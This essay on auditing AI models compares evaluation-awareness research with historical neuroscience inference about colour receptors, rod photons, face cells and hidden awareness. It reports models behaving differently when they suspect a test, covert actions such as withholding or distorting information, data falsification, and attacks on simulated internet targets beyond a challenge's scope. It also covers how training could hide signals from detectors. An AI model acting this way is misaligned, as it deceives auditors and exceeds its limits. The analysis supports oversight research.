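For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them suggested awareness of being tested, so the rate depends on how many tokens they read. If each token had the same independent chance of a positive result, a 16% rate from 50 tokens would imply a chance of about 0.35% per token, and reading 200 tokens would have given a rate of 50%. Tokens in the same transcript aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but 16% still can't mean that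 the model believed it was in a test 16% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat their measure of a model's awareness of being tested as a way to compare situations, and it passed three comparative checks. It was higher on many tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. However, on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure indicated less awareness than the model had openly stated.

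The measure also combines different kinds of recognition. Anthropic found signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and some descriptions named the benchmark. A model can recognise a well-known programming problem without suspecting that anyone is checking its goals.

Anthropic has found unstated awareness of being tested in later models too. In June 2026 it called this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant and "not always verbalized", and introduced more detailed measurements of its nature. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, gives examples of unstated awareness but no rate. In one, the model spent many simulated months supporting a lonely user, and descriptions of its activations called the conversation a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its reasoning whether the conversation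 was a role-play or a test, which makes the descriptions more believable.

How often a model mentions being tested may also become a less useful measure of how often it notices. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra often writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, sometimes almost none, and has more control over what the reasoning contains. If a later model mentions tests less often, auditors won't know whether it notices fewer of them or just writes less about them.

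### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an audit only if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. When they removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

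Researchers deleted passages about being tested from o3's reasoning in one comparison and inserted them in another. The results agreed well, with o3 taking covert actions about 24% of the time without the passages and less often with them. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour than a correlation would be. But deleting a passage leaves the clues in the prompt that led o3 to write it, so o3 may still have recognised some of the tests. An inserted passage may also remind o3 to behave well, whether or not it had already recognised the test.

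In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened activation patterns linked to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while changing random patterns had smaller effects or none. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus 4.6.

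Anthropic's result has at least two explanations. Weakening the patterns may have made the model treat the situation as real, or it may have made the model less wary in general. A less wary model would probably help more with harmful requests, where the largest change occurred.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 attempts, the model went beyond the challenge and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. The number fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only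 when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. The institute doesn't know whether that is so. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

Auditors therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it always behaves somewhat worse outside tests. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because its outputs so often mentioned being tested and because Apollo had so little time.

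OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from simulating how Astra would have continued 54,218 real coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer among tasks where neither model stated any awareness of being tested. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, argued that a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in every audit and badly afterwards. Reading the model's reasoning can't rule this out, because the model may not mention that it has recognised a test. They therefore want outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model and to have access to its full written reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to reduce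 its awareness of being tested during the company's own tests, they think outsiders should be able to do the same. They suggest running the most sensitive tests in isolated environments to protect the company's secrets.

The o3 experiment supports only part of this. The researchers needed to read and edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, but they didn't need its activations. Apollo argues for access to activations on the premise that training can suppress a model's outputs more easily than its internal signals. It gives no evidence for this premise, and because it carries out such evaluations itself, it would benefit from the access it recommends.

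The premise is plausible when a company trains only on a model's answers, because such training rewards the model for saying the right thing and puts no direct pressure on its activations. In Anthropic's auditing test, the model had learned to hide its motive, yet an agent given descriptions of its activations found the motive several times as often as an agent without them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports promising early results for internal detectors under adversarial pressure, but says the area needs much more research.

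AuditBench suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of its models harder not to confess, and the auditing agent did worse on those models with white-box tools than with plain chat. Training that targets what a model says can therefore also make internal tools less useful. The information may still have been in the activations, but an auditor benefits only if the tools can find it. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracles could fail to name a secret word that simple probes still found.

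The premise weakens if companies start using internal detectors in training. A model trained against a detector may learn to produce activations that the detector misses. Auditors would then need detectors that the company had never used in training, and would have to verify this or take the company's word for it.

Apollo also says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results. This goes too far as a description of current models. Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83% of Mythos Preview's test turns, and saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on the kinds of scenario that produced the most unstated awareness. The assumption is more reasonable as a precaution, since the methods for detecting awareness miss many cases.

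Apollo Research proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kinds of access their own evaluators used, unless a company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This proposal doesn't depend on the premise. If a company reports that its model still behaves well when steered away from awareness of being tested, an outsider who can't steer the model can't check the claim. According to Apollo, the European Code of Practice already lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators.

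### Tests that look less like tests

An auditor with only black-box access can still make tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite a multiple-choice chemistry question as a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Without access to activations, however, it is harder for the auditor to check whether the model still detected a test.

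The auditor could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the model may work out the answer only when asked, by looking back over the whole conversation, and that a deceptive model may lie.

Comparing behaviour across versions of the same test may be more useful. An auditor of the coding assistant could ask about cloud services once in the tidy format of a benchmark, and again within a long, messy project with real-looking files and an impatient user. If the assistant favours the company more in the messy version, it may be behaving better when it recognises a test, although the auditor would have to check that the added details hadn't changed the right answer. If the results are the same, the assistant may have no such habit, or the messy project may still have looked like a test.

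## Where coarse measurement found the right mechanism

By 1860, Helmholtz and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had both concluded that the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, about a century before anyone could examine one. Their main evidence was which colours looked the same to people. They were right, so measurements from outside can sometimes reveal a mechanism.

### Counting the receptors

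A person can match almost any colour by mixing three others in the right proportions. Printers were using this by about 1720, and in 1758 the astronomer Tobias Mayer described a triangle of 91 colours, each made of twelve parts divided among red, yellow and blue. Physicists writing about such mixtures often assumed that there were only three kinds of light, according to *The evolution of concepts of color vision* (Lee, 2008). This contradicted Newton, who had found a continuous range of light. In 1801 Thomas Young resolved the conflict by suggesting that there are endless kinds of light but only three kinds of receptor in the eye.

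Auditors could easily make the physicists' mistake. If a coding assistant keeps recommending one company, the cause may be the questions rather than the model. For example, most of the questions might describe businesses that the company suits best.

In modern notation, a light is written as a list *x* of its energy at, say, 31 wavelengths. Each kind of receptor multiplies the energy at each wavelength by its sensitivity there and adds up the results, which gives one number. Three kinds of receptor give three numbers, C*x*, where C is a table of sensitivities with three rows and 31 columns. Two lights look the same if they produce the same three numbers.

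The equation for EEG has the same form, and it loses information in the same way. The null space of C has 28 dimensions, so physically very different lights can look identical. But the researchers didn't need to recover the light, because they had chosen it. They wanted to know how many rows C has. Someone who adjusts three coloured lights to match another light is solving three equations with three unknowns, which normally have one solution. If the eye had four kinds of receptor, there would be four equations, and three adjustable lights would usually not be enough. If it had two kinds, two lights would do. (Sometimes the solution includes a negative amount, which means adding one of the three lights to the one the person is trying to match.)

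Maxwell tested this with a spinning disc of overlapping coloured papers. An observer could change the proportions of the colours until the centre of the disc matched the ring around it. Most people needed three colours to make a match, but colour-blind observers needed only two, plus black, as expected if they lacked one kind of receptor.

*The Young-(Helmholtz)-Maxwell Theory of Color Vision* (Heesen, 2015) describes how Helmholtz rejected Young's theory in 1852. In Young's version, yellow light stimulates the red and green receptors, so a mixture of red and green light should look exactly like yellow light. Helmholtz found that the mixture was always duller. In 1855 Maxwell explained this by assuming that every receptor responds at least slightly to every part of the spectrum, so the mixture also stimulates the third receptor, which makes the yellow paler. With that one assumption changed,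 the observation that had seemed to refute the theory supported it, and Helmholtz had accepted Maxwell's version by 1860.

### What the matches left open

Colour matches don't determine how sensitive each receptor is to each wavelength. If T is any invertible 3×3 matrix, replacing C with TC changes the three numbers but not the predicted matches. Testing more people with normal vision wouldn't help, but testing colour-blind people did, because two lights that only they confuse must differ in their effect on the receptor they lack. Later in the nineteenth century, Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici used colour-blind observers to estimate the three sensitivities, and Lee judges their curves quite good.

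Colour matching shows how many independent signals there are, not how many kinds of receptor. Two kinds of receptor with the same sensitivities would count as one. If four kinds fed into only three nerve channels, people would still need just three colours to make a match. Inferring three kinds of receptor from three signals was therefore a reasonable guess that somebody had to check.

In the 1980s, researchers including Julie Schnapf and Denis Baylor recorded the electrical currents of single cones, the receptors for colour. They found three types, and the measured responses quantitatively predicted the results of colour-matching experiments, as Wandell's lecture slides *Freudenstadt Color* show.

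Genetics provided another check. The chemist John Dalton, who was colour-blind, believed that the fluid in his eyes was tinted, and left his eyes to science. After he died in 1844, a doctor cut a hole in the back of one eye, looked through it, and saw normal colours. Modern researchers used fragments of the eye that survived in Manchester to show that Dalton had lacked the pigment most sensitive to medium wavelengths, usually called green. People had thought it was the red one, based on Dalton's own description. Lee notes that colour-blind people try to name colours as everyone else does, so their descriptions aren't always much help, and an auditor who asks a model to describe itself has a similar problem.

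Researchers had much less success explaining how colours look. According to course notes from NYU, matching experiments predict when two lights will look the same, but not how they will look. In the nineteenth century, Ewald Hering inferred from people's experience of colour that the eye has one process for red against green and another for blue against yellow. Some cells do respond in opposite ways to different colours, but according to *The Verriest Lecture* (Webster, 2020), the two main types distinguish red from blue-green and purple from yellow-green. Pure blue and pure yellow fall roughly halfway between these pairs. Researchers still disagree about whether Hering's four colours have any special status in the brain.

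The counting argument also works on language models. Llama 3.3 70B computes its roughly 128,000 logits from 8,192 numbers, so its lists of logits can vary in at most 8,192 independent ways, whatever the prompts. Someone who collected enough complete lists could find that number, which is the width of the model's layers, without seeing inside the model. As with the receptors, they could work out the 8,192 numbers behind each list only up to an unknown table T, and they would learn nothing about the model's goals.

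### One photon is enough for a rod

Rods are the receptors people use in dim light. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne inferred that a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, can make a rod respond. They did this by sitting people in the dark, showing them faint flashes, and asking whether they saw anything.

People saw a flash 60% of the time when 54 to 148 photons reached the front of the eye. Most of these photons never reached a rod. In *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*, Reichardt gives the number absorbed as 5 to 14 at most, spread over about 500 rods.

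Suppose a rod needed two photons to respond. If 5 photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 2%. For 14 photons, it is about 17%. Yet people saw these flashes 60% of the time. A later estimate of closer to 240 rods raises the chances to about 4% and 32%, which are still too low. One photon must therefore be enough to make a rod respond.

Hecht and colleagues also estimated how many photons a person needs. Identical flashes deliver varying numbers of photons, and if a flash leads to *a* absorbed photons on average, the chance of absorbing at least *k* is

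1 − e^(−*a*) × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

Someone who needs six photons to see a flash will see one that averages six photons about 55% of the time, and one twice as bright 98% of the time. Someone who needs only one photon will see some fainter flash 55% of the time, but doubling its brightness raises that only to 80%. The researchers could therefore estimate *k*, the number of photons needed, from how steeply detection rose with brightness. They didn't need to know how much light the eye loses, because it loses the same share of every flash.

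This second estimate held up less well. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* explains that rods sometimes respond in complete darkness as if they had absorbed a photon, about once every three minutes in primates. Careful observers avoid false alarms by saying "no" to weak signals. When people rated their confidence in later experiments, they could reliably detect flashes a third as bright or less. So the number of photons a person seems to need depends partly on how willing they are to say "yes". The conclusion about rods survived because it relied only on the numbers of photons and rods.

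In the late 1970s, Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded from single toad rods. Very weak flashes produced either a response or nothing, in the proportions expected if single photons triggered the responses. Researchers later found the same kind of response in primate rods.

### Finding the face cells

fMRI studies had found regions in both humans and macaques that respond more to faces than to other objects, but a stronger signal doesn't show what the individual cells are doing. If every cell in a voxel responds twice as strongly to faces, the average doubles. It also doubles if a fifth of the cells respond six times as strongly and the rest respond equally to everything. Researchers recording from single cells had reason to suspect a mixture, since they had never found a part of the macaque temporal lobe where more than 20% to 30% of cells preferred faces.

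In *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006), Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues scanned two macaques, then lowered electrodes into the largest face region in each. They showed the animals 96 pictures, 16 of them faces. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% distinguished faces from other objects by a factor of at least two. Some of these cells responded to faces by firing less, and without them the figure was 90%. A few other pictures, including a clock and an apple, also produced small responses, perhaps because they were round.

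Two later papers support this finding. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from face regions in two more macaques, where every site that responded to pictures responded most to faces. *Inferotemporal face patches are histo-architectonically distinct* reports that the regions also differ from their surroundings in tissue structure.

The scans showed where to put the electrode, though they didn't prove that nearly all the cells there preferred faces. The region was hard to locate because it lay on the lip of a fold in one animal and at the bottom of the fold in the other. A coarse signal from a model could similarly help an auditor decide which layer or part of a transcript to ask about. The auditor would still need access to the finer detail afterwards.

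### Awareness that behaviour didn't show

Some people with severe brain injuries don't visibly respond to any command. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 such adults at six centres. They asked them to do tasks such as imagining a game of tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response in the brain with fMRI, EEG or both. Sixty of the patients (25%) showed one. A doctor who relied on behaviour would have concluded that none of the 60 could follow a command.

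This inference is much safer than guessing what someone is thinking from which brain region is active. The researchers chose when to give each command, and in the fMRI studies they also decided beforehand where to look. The patient had to keep doing the task for minutes, so unrelated activity was unlikely to fit the pattern.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, and only 43 (38%) had a positive scan or EEG. Even among healthy people, the tests had detected between 70% and 100%. The tasks demand more concentration than squeezing a doctor's hand, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

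The 25% figure is also uncertain, because the rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. When patients had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate or that the two methods may measure different things, though false positives at some centres could also contribute. Patients' later recovery supports the method. Earlier studies found that patients with these hidden responses recovered faster than those without them and were doing better a year after their injury.

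This is the success in neuroscience closest to what auditors want from a model's internals, because a coarse internal signal corrected a wrong conclusion from behaviour. However, the patients were trying to cooperate, which a model with a hidden objective may not do. Auditors could still copy the design by telling a model to keep a particular subject in mind during randomly chosen replies about something else, then checking whether the company's activation summaries show it. If the summaries miss most of these cases, finding no sign of a hidden objective in them is not reassuring.

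### Why these inferences worked

Each of these studies addressed a narrow question, such as how many receptors there are or whether a patient can follow a particular command. Auditors can also use a model's outputs to settle narrow questions, such as how large a fairness gap is or whether a coding assistant still recommends a company when a rival is cheaper. Outputs are less suited to settling whether the model has goals that its makers didn't intend, which is more like asking what a colour looks like.

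The studies of colour and of faint light also had a model precise enough for measurements to show where it was wrong. Young's version failed on yellow, and Maxwell could see what to change. Colour matching is especially convenient because the receptors' absorption of a mixture is the sum of their absorption of each light. *Foundations of Vision* (Wandell, 1995) explains that if a system passes tests of this additivity, researchers can use them to characterise it completely. Language models fail such tests badly, since a model's response to two sentences together is rarely the sum of its responses to each. Auditors therefore can't expect a theory of the whole model, but they can state a suspicion precisely enough to derive a prediction from it.

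Researchers learned more by changing what they tested than by repeating the same test. Testing colour-blind observers let them distinguish theories that they couldn't tell apart with ordinary observers, and varying the brightness of flashes let them work out how many photons a person needed before reporting a flash.

An independent check then showed which conclusions were right. Researchers could check the macaque findings in the same animals, but the single-cone recordings that tested Maxwell's theory came more than a century after it. Young's theory remained controversial long after he proposed it, and a sceptic could reasonably have doubted it before those recordings.

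Successes are easy to pick in hindsight, and even a narrow question can get a wrong answer. According to NYU, Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, argued in 1959 from striking colour demonstrations that the eye has only two types of cone. He had dismissed the colour-matching experiments that ruled this out. Receptors are also easier to study than AI models in one important respect, because a model's responses can change when the input looks like a test.

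### What auditors have that neuroscientists lack

Auditors can run far more trials than researchers who test people, and could send a model 30,000 prompts in an afternoon. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether a person, and not just a rod cell in the eye, can detect one photon. After six to eight training sessions, three men did 30,767 trials in a dark chamber, in up to 20 sessions each of about two hours. Only 2,420 trials were usable, because the light source usually produced no photon. In those trials, the men chose correctly between two moments 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guessing would produce a result that good about one time in twenty, so the evidence was weak, although the men did better when they felt confident.

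The trials also affected one another, since for several seconds after one photon, the next seemed easier to detect. A model, by contrast, normally starts each new conversation with the same weights and no memory of the last one.

Auditors can also work with identical copies of a model. Tsao and colleagues had to find the face region separately in each macaque, but a feature in one copy of a model is in the same place in every other copy. Given the same text, weights and random draws, a model should also repeat the same calculation, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. An auditor can then change one word and attribute any difference to that word.

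Finally, a developer can save a model at every stage of training. Doctors seldom have a scan of a stroke patient's brain from before the stroke, but an auditor could in principle compare a model from before and after the training that may have given it a goal. The developer can also make models for the audit, such as randomised networks for comparison or a model trained without some suspicious data. A model trained without that data would serve much the same purpose as Maxwell's colour-blind observers, because it would lack only the thing under investigation.

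An ordinary API gives auditors only part of this:

| Advantage | What an API usually allows | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Many trials | Thousands of prompts, within limits on speed and cost | Higher limits, or enough time to use them |
| Identical copies | Many conversations at once with what should be the same model | The weights, and proof that every conversation uses the same ones |
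| Exact replay | Sending the same text again, sometimes with less randomness | The hidden instructions, the random draws and the activations |
| Earlier versions | Older released models, until the company retires them | Saved versions from during training, and versions made for comparison |

Running many trials is the only one of these advantages that auditors can largely get without the developer's help. It is also the least useful for distinguishing two explanations that predict the same answers. One earlier version of the model would help more with that than another million prompts, just as people who lacked a receptor helped researchers studying colour vision.

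Developers could also let auditors test one model and sell the public another. Auditors can partly check this by opening an ordinary account, sending the same prompts to both models, and comparing how often each answer appears. They would probably notice a substantially different model, but not one that differs only when a prompt contains a trigger they haven't tried.
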